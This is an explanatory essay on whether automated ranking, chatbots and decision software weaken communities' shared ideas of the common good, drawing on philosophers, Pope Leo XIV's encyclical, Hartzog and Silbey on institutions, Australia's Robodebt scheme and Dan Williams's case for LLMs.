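# Does AI Threaten Shared Ideas of the Common Good?

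## What a shared conception of the common good is, and which judgements machines now make

The common good is the set of facilities and interests that members of a community have an obligation to one another to care for together, such as roads, courts, clean air, public schools and freedom of speech. People have always disagreed about what it includes, and much of politics is about that disagreement. Software now does some of the work involved. Ranking systems choose which posts and articles people see. Chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce language), explain public questions and draft arguments about them. Other systems screen applications, score options and sometimes make the final decision.

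The mechanisation of judgement here means that automated systems take over selecting, weighing or deciding that people used to do. Critics fear that it weakens a community's ability to form and keep a shared idea of its common good. Others expect it to help, and some doubt that communities ever had much of a shared idea to lose. Much of the dispute depends on what a community shares when it shares such an idea, and on which judgements machines have actually taken over.

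### A standpoint for public argument

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Common Good*, Waheed Hussain and Margaret Kohn explain the idea through the obligations that come with a relationship. Members of a family have to look after the family home because being a family requires them to care about each other's shelter and safety. Members of a university have to look after academic freedom on campus for a similar reason. Citizens have a looser relationship, but it still obliges them to maintain certain facilities because those facilities serve interests that every citizen has. The facilities and interests together make up the common good. They also give citizens a shared standpoint for debating law and policy, including which facilities they are obliged to maintain, which to expand or cut, and what to build next.

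Hussain and Kohn use a public library as one example. Suppose a town is short of money and its council must decide whether to keep its library open. A resident could ask herself how often she goes there. If she reasons from the common good, she asks which of the interests shared by everyone in town the library serves, and whether the townspeople owe it to one another to maintain it. She may conclude that she should help pay for the library even if she never borrows a book.

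Two residents can share a conception of the common good and still disagree about whether their town should have a library. Both might hold that the town owes its children somewhere to read, while one thinks the school could provide it more cheaply. They agree on which interests count, and they can appeal to those interests when they argue. But if one of them thinks other people's children are no concern of hers, she won't see her neighbour's best reason as a reason at all. So a survey of how many people agree on a policy measures only part of what matters here.

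The common good is easily confused with total welfare, but it can't be defined without first knowing how people are related to one another. A utilitarian ignores those relationships and asks which use of the library's budget would produce the greatest sum of pleasure over pain. If the money would do slightly more good in a distant country, the utilitarian would send it there. Hussain and Kohn give a harsher example, in which a theory that judges outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person in the world may require parents to harm their own child for a small gain to others. Utilitarian reasoning can still support concern for the common good. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wanted citizens to take an active interest in public affairs because he thought this arrangement would produce the most utility.

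The common good is different from what economists call "public goods", which are goods that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use doesn't diminish for others. Maximilian Jaede's *The Concept of the Common Good*, a working paper for a British Academy project, mentions street lighting as a common example. A library doesn't meet this definition, since staff can turn away anyone without a card and two people can't borrow the same copy at once, but few people would conclude that it lies outside the common good. The economists' term helps explain when markets will supply too little of something, but it doesn't cover what neighbours owe each other.

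### The private society

Philosophers from Tocqueville to Rawls have described a community that has lost the common good altogether. Hussain and Kohn call it a private society. Its members care only about their lives as private individuals, though they needn't be selfish. A member may love her family, help her friends, campaign for the school that her own and her neighbours' children attend, and vote in national elections when the result could affect her street. But she takes no interest in how the result affects citizens she will never meet, or in whether the country's laws are fair.

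One complaint about such a society is that it would lack things everybody wants, such as national defence, because each person would leave the cost to someone else. That complaint applies to a society of pure egoists, and a state with the power to tax can largely solve this problem. But philosophers in the common good tradition hold that a private society is defective even if it runs well, with high salaries attracting judges and legislators, mutual surveillance keeping them at their work, and nobody neglecting a public duty.

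The practical reason some of them give is that incentives eventually run out. During the Watergate scandal, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the special prosecutor who was investigating Nixon's abuses of power. Richardson resigned instead, a career sacrifice that no pay scheme would have compensated. The deeper and more contestable reason is that citizens owe each other a certain kind of concern as well as a certain kind of conduct. Parents who feed and clothe their children only to avoid a fine have failed them, even if the children never go hungry. Likewise, on this view, a Supreme Court justice who issued sound rulings purely for the salary would be falling short.

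Much of the argument about AI depends on whether that analogy with parents holds. According to Hussain and Kohn, most conceptions of the common good describe a way of reasoning that has to occur in citizens' actual thinking, so reaching the correct result another way doesn't satisfy them. If these conceptions are right, software that always made the best possible decision about the library could still leave the town a private society, with good services but residents who don't care about one another. If only outcomes matter, the remaining concern is how accurate and fair the software is. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with the parents and the fine, as long as the children are well, will probably find much of the case against automated judgement unpersuasive.

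### Whose interests count, and who settles it

People who accept all this still disagree about how private interests should count. On a communal conception, citizens should set aside their private and group interests and think about the interests they have simply as citizens. Hussain and Kohn compare this to a family whose house is on fire, where everyone tries to save the house and nobody bargains over whose bedroom to save first. In the library case, residents should ask what the town as a whole needs to stay informed and educated.

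A distributive conception starts from the claims of different groups. Pensioners come to the library for company, some families have no internet connection at home, and commuters pay for the library but never use it. Their claims compete, so the conception needs a principle for weighing them. One candidate is John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only where they do the most for the least advantaged. The political theorist Joshua Cohen offers it as one suitable reading of the common good. But Rawls himself wanted citizens to argue from their equal standing as far as possible, and to turn to the difference principle mainly when common interests alone could not decide an issue.

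Which of these conceptions we adopt affects how suspicious we should be of software. Under a distributive view, somebody has to divide the town into groups and estimate what each would lose, which computers are good at. A communal view asks residents to stop thinking of themselves as pensioners or commuters for a while. Systems that tailor what each person sees to their existing interests seem to make that harder, though whether they do in practice is an empirical question.

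People also disagree about where the content of the common good comes from. Substantive conceptions specify it directly. Aristotle identified it with the good life of the citizens (he left out women and slaves), which they could live only by taking part in public affairs. Thomas Aquinas identified it with God, and Rawls with conditions such as equal basic liberties. Procedural conceptions define it as whatever the right kind of process produces. Jaede takes as the model Joshua Cohen's account of deliberative democracy, in which the common good is what equal citizens arrive at through deliberation. In deliberation, people give reasons, hear other people's and may change their minds before deciding. One of Cohen's conditions is that private money must not dominate the agendas of political parties.

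If the common good has a fixed content, a machine could in principle discover it, much as a doctor can find a disease without the patient's help. On a procedural conception, people's deliberation determines the common good, so a machine that reported it in advance would be making it up. Interfering with deliberation is also more serious on this view, because it damages the common good itself and not just people's knowledge of it. Pluralists, who see politics as fair bargaining between groups, doubt that democracy needs a shared conception of the common good.

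### Four things a threat could mean

With these distinctions in hand, the claim that AI threatens shared ideas of the common good can mean at least four things.

- People stop sharing a conception. The residents still have views about the library, but they no longer recognise the same interests as counting, and their arguments go past each other.
- People stop caring about one. The town drifts towards a private society. It may be perfectly calm, with low turnout at the library meeting and no quarrel to speak of.
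- People lose the skill of forming one. That skill depends on practical judgement, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and decide what to do when no rule settles it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thinks that people acquire a common good through what he calls "communal learning", and a town that seldom has to work anything out together gets little practice.
- People share a conception that someone else wrote. Marx and Engels made this charge long before computers: every ruling class, they argued, has to present its own interest as the common interest of all. The modern suspects would be the companies that build AI systems, or the governments that regulate them.

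These four threats can occur separately, and evidence that eases one fear can deepen another. If researchers found that chatbots nudge people of all parties towards the same opinions, that would reassure someone who fears that people will stop sharing a conception of the common good, but alarm someone who fears that a company will write the one they share. No single kind of study will cover all four threats. Polls can pick up disagreement and, less well, indifference. A loss of skill would show only when people had to manage without the machine. To find out who writes the shared conception, researchers would have to study whoever trains and instructs the models, rather than the public.

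### Ranking

In the town with the endangered library, many residents will first hear of the threat through a feed on their phones. Feeds and chatbots are both forms of automated mediation because they stand between people and information, or between people and each other. The feed's software orders the available posts, usually by the clicks, likes, replies or viewing time it predicts each will get, a method called engagement-based ranking. A post accusing the council of despising the elderly may therefore appear above the one with the budget figures. People wrote both posts, but the software chose which of them a given resident would see, and when. Newspaper editors have always made such choices, though a local editor made one selection for the whole town, while a feed makes a different one for each reader.

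This is how a majority of people now get at least some of their news. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's Digital News Report is the largest regular survey on the subject, and its 2026 edition drew on almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. It found that 54% use social media and video networks for news, which for the first time exceeds the share who use news organisations' own websites and apps, as reported in The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Trust in news stands at 37%, the lowest since the series began in 2015. The survey also found that Facebook's use as a source of news, which had been declining, grew again after the company altered its algorithm to make publishers' content more prominent, Press Gazette reported. The timing doesn't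 prove that the new algorithm caused the recovery, but a link would be unsurprising.

### Composing

A resident who wants more than the feed offers can ask a chatbot whether the town should keep its library. The chatbot selects the considerations, orders and weighs them, and writes them up in fluent prose for her alone. Her neighbour, who phrased the question differently, may get a different emphasis. A campaigner can use the same chatbot to write letters to the council, and a councillor can use it to draft the replies.

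Composing text takes more judgement than ranking it. Each post in a feed has an author, often a neighbour, whom the reader can challenge or meet at the library, but nobody in town is answerable for the chatbot's paragraph. In *Common Goods and AI*, Patrick Riordan, a Jesuit political philosopher at Oxford, asks whether we will start to hear words differently, even when a person is speaking, if they no longer come only from people. He writes from within the Catholic social tradition, to which the papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* also belongs.

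OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, puts the company's total at 1.2 billion weekly users. CTV News reported that it had 900 million in late February. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Luis Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two totals can't be added together because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products.

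Only a small part of this use is for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that the share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and that just 1% called them their main source. Growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, while Press Gazette noted no rise in the UK or the US. Using chatbots for news is more common among young people (17% of the youngest group against 5% of the oldest), people who already follow the news closely, and people at either political extreme.

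What people do with chatbots matters more here than the headline percentage:

| What people who use chatbots for news ask them to do | Share of those users |
|---|---|
| Answer a follow-up question | 42% |
| Give the latest news | 35% |
| Summarise the news | 34% |
| Assess how reliable a news source is | 33% |
| Make a story easier to understand | 30% |

Deciding whom to believe is clearly a judgement, and a third of these users leave at least some of it to chatbots. Only around half of users say they always or often click through to the original source. Across the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they clicked through that often. The survey probably understates how often chatbots shape views on public questions, because people who ask one about library funding may not think of that as getting news.

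### Preparing and making decisions

Before the council decides, its staff might use software to forecast visitor numbers, sort a thousand consultation replies into themes and score the options for closing, keeping or shrinking the library. The councillors still vote, but the software has ranked their options and determined what was left out of the summary they read. Here the software helps prepare a decision, whereas it makes decisions if the council lets it set each branch's opening hours every week without anyone's approval.

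Companies now sell this sort of decision-making as a product. *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, by the Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 (2026), describes the "Decisions API" that OpenAI released at its September event, which lets other firms' software call on one of OpenAI's models to choose among preset options within a fraction of a second. The company also launched agents that stay on permanently, including versions for accounting, marketing and legal posts. Somebody has to write the preset options first, and in the library's case that may be most of the decision, because a choice between "keep" and "close" already excludes moving the books into the school.

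User numbers are a poor guide to this kind of mechanisation, because a bank's software can turn down a mortgage applicant who doesn't use any AI product. Traffic from businesses that have built AI models into their own products gives a rough hint. Rijo reports that Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute for such businesses in the autumn of 2026, more than four times the level of a year earlier. But that figure covers every use businesses make of the models, and it doesn't show how many decisions about people are included.

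Riordan grants that machines may read job or mortgage applications without tiredness, boredom or prejudice, and that AI-aided diagnosis can beat a physician's. His concern rests on a distinction between two senses of a common good. In the practical sense, it is whatever people cooperate to get, which for the town is a sensible decision about its library. In the perfective sense, it is how cooperating improves the people themselves, by making them better able to deal with one another and live with the result. A machine might improve the decision while the residents develop less of this ability.

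Riordan applies this to what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of people who lose a democratic decision to accept it. Residents who lose the argument over the library may find it easier to accept being outvoted by neighbours who heard them out than to accept a low score from a model, even a fair one. He leaves the question open and offers no evidence that consent has weakened anywhere so far. People could also accept the model's score more readily in a town where they trust the software more than the council.

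## The case that automated judgement weakens a community's grasp of its common good

Two arguments make up most of the case against automated judgement. One is about people who stop judging for themselves, and the other is about the courts, universities and newspapers through which a community argues over its affairs. Both would apply even if the software made no mistakes, for instance in deciding for a town council which libraries to keep.

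The argument about people turns on practical judgement:

1. People acquire practical judgement, and keep it, by using it.
2. When a community delegates judgements to machines, its members use their own less.
3. People without practical judgement can't work out what their common good is.
4. So a community that delegates enough of its judgements will lose its grasp of its common good.

The conclusion follows from the premises, although nobody has said how much delegation is "enough". The premises themselves are harder to assess.

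### Learning to judge by judging

Premise 1 comes from Aristotle, who called practical judgement *phronesis*. In his "function argument", he claims that a thing is good when it does its characteristic work well. The characteristic work of human beings is to reason about what to do, so people flourish by reasoning well, and they get better at it through repetition. Suppose the library asks a resident for money. No formula gives the right amount, so she has to judge whether the appeal is honest, what she can afford this month and whether other causes need the money more. On Aristotle's account, she becomes generous by making many such choices as a generous person would.

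Philosophers have long doubted parts of this. Eyes and carpenters have functions, but it doesn't follow that human beings as such have one, and the early utilitarians understood happiness as pleasure rather than as a kind of work. But Premise 1 doesn't depend on the function argument. It requires only that judgement, like other skills, improves with use and fades without it. Researchers can measure whether people's judgement does fade when they rely on AI, and some have begun to.

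The psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe describe what losing the practice of judgement meant to Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. She had to sentence a man who had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. She gave him eleven months, less than the legal minimum, and let him out during the day to work. He served the sentence and found a new job. But the prosecution appealed and a higher court insisted on the minimum, so Forer imposed it and then resigned. A fixed rule, not a computer, took away her discretion, and its writers may well have had a decent reason for it, such as wanting similar cases to receive similar sentences.

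Most people have never sentenced anyone, approved a mortgage or hired a teacher. If software takes over those decisions, the officials who used to make them lose practice, but everyone else loses nothing directly. The argument therefore depends on judgement being a general ability, so that a bank manager who has spent years assessing applicants brings some of that skill to a meeting about the library. The Oxford philosopher Tasioulas (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that people who have a real say at work develop powers of reason and sociability that also serve them in democratic deliberation. He treats this as obvious and cites no measurements, and many shrewd managers do badly at public meetings. The practice that bears most directly on the common good happens in juries, union branches, parents' committees and council chambers, so delegating those decisions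 to software would support the conclusion more strongly than automating lending would.

### What a machine takes over

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's short summary of the same name, deciding is a computational activity that could ultimately be programmed, while choosing comes from judgement, which can take in emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

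In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a hostile review by a fellow AI researcher, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer might attain. Readers often miss this and take him to have said that computers would never be clever enough. He argued that a computer gets its knowledge of the world through a different kind of experience from ours, so its intelligence must remain alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but insists that they "ought not be given such tasks".

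McCarthy had asked what could be wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. He feared that patients would learn from the machine to see themselves as objects. The idea that delegation changes how people see themselves is more speculative than premise 2, which is only that they get less practice.

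The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, called for more evidence and less prohibition, arguing that a computer's competence at any kind of decision is an empirical matter. A good record is enough when the standards are clear, as in picking winning horses, but when they are fuzzy, as in marking students' work, an evaluator has to examine the justifications. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections and could explain its advice. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. When Moor wrote, nobody knew whether computers would match people at most intellectual tasks. They now match people at a great many, which has seriously weakened objections to delegation based on incompetence. Weizenbaum's objection did not depend on computers being incompetent, and premise 2 becomes more plausible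 as the machines improve, because people have less reason to do the work themselves.

*Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, by the management scholars Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, gives a fuller account of how people come to stop judging. They contrast judgement with "reckoning", the processing of data by calculation and rules. A councillor who consults a forecast of visitor numbers is using reckoning as part of judgement. But reckoning can't include judgement, because a value can enter a calculation only after someone has turned it into a fixed quantity or rule. By then, they argue, nobody is still asking which values the particular situation calls for. They expect this to happen even in well-meant attempts to build "responsible AI", since these also have to translate morality into something a machine can process.

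Tasioulas criticises the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors for treating bail as essentially a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. This framing makes bail a problem that an algorithm can solve, but it leaves out the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants. Two judges who weigh these things differently may both be reasonable, so some of the variation that a statistician would call error may be acceptable disagreement.

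Moser and colleagues, writing before chatbots became common, describe AI as machines that pursue predefined goals and are insensitive to context. That description fits the systems of their time better than it fits chatbots. When a resident asks a chatbot about the library, it will raise considerations that nobody entered in advance, and it will probably change its answer if she mentions that the school has no books. It is debatable whether this counts as judgement, but Premise 2 doesn't depend on whether it does, because a resident who is satisfied with the answer has stopped weighing the question.

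Some philosophers deny that calculation can replace judgement at all, because somebody has to decide what to measure, which data to use and what the output means. A recipe may call for a dash of salt, but whoever programs a cake-making machine has to settle how much that is, and when and where to add it. These philosophers seem to be right, but that does little to reassure someone worried about premise 2, because one programmer now decides on the salt for everybody who eats the cake, and the cooks who used to taste the dough no longer need to.

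People whom machines free from routine decisions might still use their judgement elsewhere, in family life, hobbies or local politics, but this depends on policies that give them secure leisure and on their using it actively. They begin to lose practice at work, by contrast, as soon as the software arrives.

### Whether a people can find its good without judging

Premise 3 would be false if the common good were simply the total of what people want. A council could then serve the common good by surveying residents, adding up their preferences and acting on the result, even if nobody in town had any judgement left. Tasioulas notes that proposals for "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, often assume that the purpose of politics is to add up preferences.

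He rejects the assumption. People's preferences may rest on prejudice or false information, or on having adapted to oppression. Enough bloodthirsty spectators in a Roman arena could also outvote the Christians facing the lions. He also thinks that some values can't be ranked on a common scale. For someone choosing between teaching and surgery, neither may be the best career, though both are better than a third. In such cases no calculation can find the best option because there isn't one, and people develop their characters partly by choosing. The same may well be true of a town that has to choose between its library and its youth club.

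The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave an influential account of judging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt*, she died in 1975 before finishing the volume on judging in her last major work, and related lecture notes appeared in 1982. For Arendt, a person judges a public matter by imagining it from the standpoints of others. The resulting judgement can claim validity only for those whose standpoints the person has considered, so it is more than a private taste but never a proof. In "Lying in Politics", her 1971 essay on the leaked Pentagon Papers, Arendt complained that the officials behind the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated". Weizenbaum took up the contrast in his book's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*.

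Arendt's idea is close to the shared standpoint that a conception of the common good provides. A resident who imagines how a lonely pensioner, and then a commuter, would see the library's closure is already reasoning about what the town's members owe each other. A chatbot can list those standpoints in seconds, probably along with some she would have missed, and if she then thinks them through, it has helped her to judge. But *Re-thinking Judgment and Opinion as Political Speech in Hannah Arendt’s Political Thought* adds that judgement for Arendt is also a kind of speech, offered in the presence of others. On that reading, a view she works out alone with a chatbot is incomplete until she has put it to neighbours who can answer back.

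So premise 3 holds on Arendt's view and on procedural conceptions of the common good. It is weaker on substantive conceptions, which allow that an expert or a machine could find the answer. Weizenbaum would have resisted even this, since he told McCarthy that he didn't believe people need "expert" guidance on moral questions.

Tasioulas has another reason for keeping citizens involved, which would hold even if their skills never declined. He compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. Most patients want the most accurate diagnosis and don't much care whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But something seems lost when a robot judge passes sentence, even if it is less biased than a human judge, because the defendant no longer faces a fellow citizen who shares in human solidarity and can be held accountable. Likewise, taking part in democratic decisions affirms people's status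 as free and equal members of the community. This argument is persuasive for sentencing and for the library, but much less so for bus timetables, where most people would happily take the better one.

Some citizens are willing to delegate political decisions to AI. Tasioulas cites a 2021 poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. Some respondents may only have been expressing dissatisfaction with their current members, but the result still counts against the view that companies or officials are forcing delegation on an unwilling public.

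### Leo XIV on selection that nobody answers for

Pope Leo XIV raises these worries in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching) of May 2026, which addresses "all men and women of goodwill" as well as Catholics. He contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The builders of Babel had one language, one technology and one direction, and ended up unable to understand each other. When Nehemiah rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem, he gave each family a section and listened to its concerns. Leo asks his readers to build AI the way Nehemiah built the walls, rather than reject it.

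He starts from the Second Vatican Council's definition of the common good as all the social conditions that help people, in groups or individually, to reach their fulfilment. He warns against reading this as a list. The common good is a "plus" that comes from people's interaction, rather than the sum of individual benefits or the overlap between particular interests, and only collective effort can achieve and protect it. Pursuing it turns a collection of individuals into a people. They will still disagree, but dialogue can give them basic agreements from which to build a shared vision.

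Leo sees the obstacle as what Pope Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. Technology then becomes the standard for judging everything else rather than a tool. Leo also shares the worry behind premise 1. He says quick answers make life easier but can encourage excessive reliance and weaken people's own creativity and judgement.

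Leo's most distinctive point is that when an algorithm in practice selects who is worthy, and no person is responsible for the selection, political responsibility disappears too. Decisions about jobs, credit, public services and even reputations may pass entirely to systems without compassion, forgiveness or the hope that people can change. Excluding people this way looks neutral, so it is hard to object to. He therefore wants people to examine how a system classifies and what it leaves out, as well as what they use it for.

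He bases part of this on the view that AI systems have no moral conscience and don't understand what they produce. Some philosophers and AI researchers would dispute the claim about understanding, but the point about responsibility doesn't depend on it, because a rejected applicant couldn't vote a system out of office even if it understood her perfectly.

Leo applies the same reasoning to "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. He wouldn't be satisfied with a more moral AI if a few people had determined its morality, because their vision would become the "invisible infrastructure" of these systems. He wants communities to be able to discuss the systems' ethical frameworks openly. Who controls those frameworks now is a separate factual question.

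Leo's call for open discussion of the values in AI systems is in some tension with his view that certain truths, above all the dignity of every person, come before any discussion and aren't negotiable. Someone with a purely procedural conception of the common good will ask who decided that. Leo answers that rights without such a foundation are unsafe, since those in power could one day deny them after winning an apparent consensus from a frightened or manipulated population. This is a serious reply, but it means that he and the proceduralist want to protect public argument for different reasons.

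Leo also calls truth a common good, one that doesn't belong to those with power or influence. Establishing facts in public takes trust and shared practices as well as checking and argument, so centralised or automated control can't do it. He cites Arendt's warning that the ideal subjects of totalitarian rule are people who can no longer tell fact from fiction. His remedies include more transparent selection of content, serious journalism, and schools that teach pupils when not to use AI. He admits that the Church has not always pursued the facts honestly, and repeats Francis's thanks to the journalists who exposed abuse within it.

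### The argument from institutions

The Church's history suggests why a community needs more than individuals with good judgement. It needs newspapers that can publish what a powerful body would prefer to hide, and courts that can act on it. A separate argument against automated judgement starts here:

1. A community forms and corrects its idea of the common good largely through institutions such as courts, universities and the press.
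2. These institutions depend on expertise handed from person to person, on decisions that leave room for reflection and dissent, and on people's willingness to deal with one another.
3. AI systems erode all of these.
4. So AI systems weaken a community's means of forming and correcting its idea of the common good.

Most of this case comes from *How AI Destroys Institutions* by Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Paul Horwitz, in a review for Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss new work, explains that by an institution they mean the norms and values that govern a field such as medicine or education. A hospital or a newspaper is an organisation that gives those norms a material form. By this definition, a newspaper could keep publishing, and even making money, after journalism had ceased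 to exist as an institution.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI erodes expertise because people learn a profession slowly, from those who already practise it, and handing the thinking to a machine interrupts that learning. A young reporter who lets software summarise every council meeting, for example, may never learn to recognise which remark in the third hour is newsworthy. Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI removes the points in institutional decisions at which someone can pause, object or refuse, for the sake of speed. They see dissent at these points as a source of moral courage, which institutions need in order to adapt. They also argue that systems which tailor themselves to each user get people out of the habit of dealing with others who are difficult or different. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) reports their view that most of this harm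 comes from AI working as intended rather than from misuse.

Hartzog and Silbey's premise about what institutions depend on is hard to fault, since a court that issued correct rulings without giving reasons or hearing objections would struggle to keep people's respect. However, their premise about AI is far too broad. They say that AI systems extinguish the valuable features of institutions "at every turn", but a transcription tool that lets deaf residents follow a council meeting plainly doesn't. The argument would be easier to defend if it named the uses that do the damage, such as replacing the work through which beginners learn.

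Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, questions more generally what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with, in the abstract of his reply, which *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints. They seem to mean universities devoted to free inquiry and a press that holds power to account, but real universities and newspapers often fall well short of that. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all, rather than good legal advice. Perlman wants people to look at actual institutions, distinguish between uses of AI and weigh the harms of each against its benefits. He disclosed that Anthropic's AI model Claude had helped him draft the reply, and Horwitz remarks that law school deans have their own reasons to favour AI, but neither fact makes Perlman's question easier to answer.

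Horwitz reads the dispute as one between ordinary cost-benefit analysis and precaution. If the loss of civic institutions would be catastrophic and irreversible, then waiting for a full tally of costs and benefits is a mistake. Of the losses that Hartzog and Silbey fear, the loss of expertise looks the hardest to reverse, so the case for precaution is strongest there. A council that regrets automating a decision can put a person back in charge next month, but if law firms stop training beginners for twenty years, there may be nobody left to teach the next ones.

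Horwitz also thinks Perlman's question is somewhat beside the point, since Hartzog and Silbey care about institutions as social processes and not only about what they deliver. But the question leads him to a different doubt about their argument, which is that much of the institutional decline came before AI. His example is the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters revolted against the editor of the separate opinion section and the publisher gave way. Horwitz thinks these reporters no longer accepted the roles and rules of their own institution, though others would describe them more kindly. He concludes that AI is accelerating a decline that was already under way. If so, restricting AI would slow the decline but not stop it.

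### Robodebt

Critics of automated government often point to Australia's Robodebt scheme, which from 2015 to 2019 demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme used rule-based automation with a simple central calculation and no trained model.

The government compared the yearly earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly earnings that people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency. If the figures didn't match, the system prompted the person to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs held years before. If she didn't reply, or no longer had her payslips, the software could spread her yearly earnings evenly over the fortnights and calculate a debt from the average.

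Averaging yearly earnings across fortnights gives the right answer for someone who earns the same every fortnight, but often a wrong one for everyone else. Suppose a student has no work for 13 fortnights and claims benefits, then earns A$1,000 in each of the other 13 and claims nothing. Benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But her yearly earnings of A$13,000 average A$500 a fortnight, so the software treats her as having earned A$500, or A$400 above the threshold, in each fortnight when she had no work. It calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for A$2,600.

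Before Robodebt, staff sometimes averaged incomes, but they also contacted employers and checked records. The new system left most of that work to the recipients, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled against debts based on averaging, but the department neither appealed nor stopped the practice. The government conceded that a debt of this kind was invalid only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. The judge who approved a later settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

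Much of this fits Hartzog and Silbey's account of short-circuited decisions, because the scheme had removed the step at which an official might have noticed that a woman was out of work for half the year. It also fits Leo's description of exclusion that looks neutral, since the letters presented a guess as a calculation and left the recipient to disprove it. Yet ministers and senior officials were responsible throughout. They chose the method and kept it after the warnings, so the software alone doesn't explain the failure. Perlman could fairly say that this is how a real institution performed, and that an honest comparison has to start there.

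Robodebt gives little support to the argument from practical judgement. Some of Centrelink's own staff saw what was wrong and told their superiors, who ignored them. Their judgement had lost its power to affect the outcome, which is a different problem from judgement withering through lack of use and needs a different remedy. Institutions including the courts, legal aid services and the press took about four years to stop the scheme, and they did so by the slow human methods that Hartzog and Silbey want to protect.

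The case also doesn't show whether AI would have done better or worse. A model trained on past cases might have accounted for the uneven earnings of students and casual workers, who would then not have received the letters. It might also have made mistakes that were harder to challenge. Amato's lawyers could attack a single formula that the government had applied to hundreds of thousands of people. Moser and colleagues mention a Dutch programme against child-benefit fraud whose consequences led the government to resign in 2021. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model trained on earlier cases to choose some claims for scrutiny, and parents had no formula to check.

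## The case that AI systems can rebuild common ground

Unlike the software behind the Robodebt bills, a chatbot can be questioned by anyone for as long as they like. Partly for this reason, the philosopher Dan Williams expects chatbots to improve public debate. He made this case in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, published in his newsletter, Conspicuous Cognition, on 3 March 2026. He argues that social media moved influence over public opinion from experts to ordinary people, and that LLMs, which he calls a "technocratising" force, are moving some of it back. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word from his essay to a *Financial Times* article later that month, in which John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea empirically.

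### From experts to the public and back

Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, puts more weight on the loss of gatekeepers than on the algorithmic manipulation that many critics of social media see. Editors and producers used to decide which views reached a large audience. Once platforms let people bypass them, beliefs that many people already held became visible and normal. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams at length on what followed. In Western democracies the newly audible views included xenophobia, conspiracy theories and quack science, and politicians could now mobilise people around them. Williams also accepts part of the critics' case, agreeing that engagement-based ranking favours divisive posts and that pundits learn from instant feedback to perform for their followers.

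His case for LLMs starts with their answers, which he finds heavily skewed towards expert opinion. They can also tailor their explanation of that opinion to the person asking. Suppose a resident believes that the council is closing the library to sell the site to a developer. Someone writing a leaflet has to guess what readers doubt, but a chatbot can address the particular planning notice that made her suspicious, and it won't get irritable at her tenth question. Experts who correct the public often sound condescending, so accepting the correction can feel like accepting a lower status. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that has covered the essay in detail, Williams thinks LLMs avoid this "status threat" and so can persuade people whom experts only annoy.

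The economist Lionel Page seems to expect the opposite. In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) argues that AI will weaken experts' power in the market for ideas. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a Covid treatment and told a critic in a television debate, "I'm not you; I'm a doctor and a scientist." That reply works less well on someone who can check the evidence herself. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) extends the point to politicians, whose claims citizens could check against the evidence and the politicians' past statements. The two views are compatible if we distinguish a profession's consensus from the claims of its individual members. A chatbot that passes on the consensus would make it more influential and reduce the influence of any one member who relies on a title for authority.

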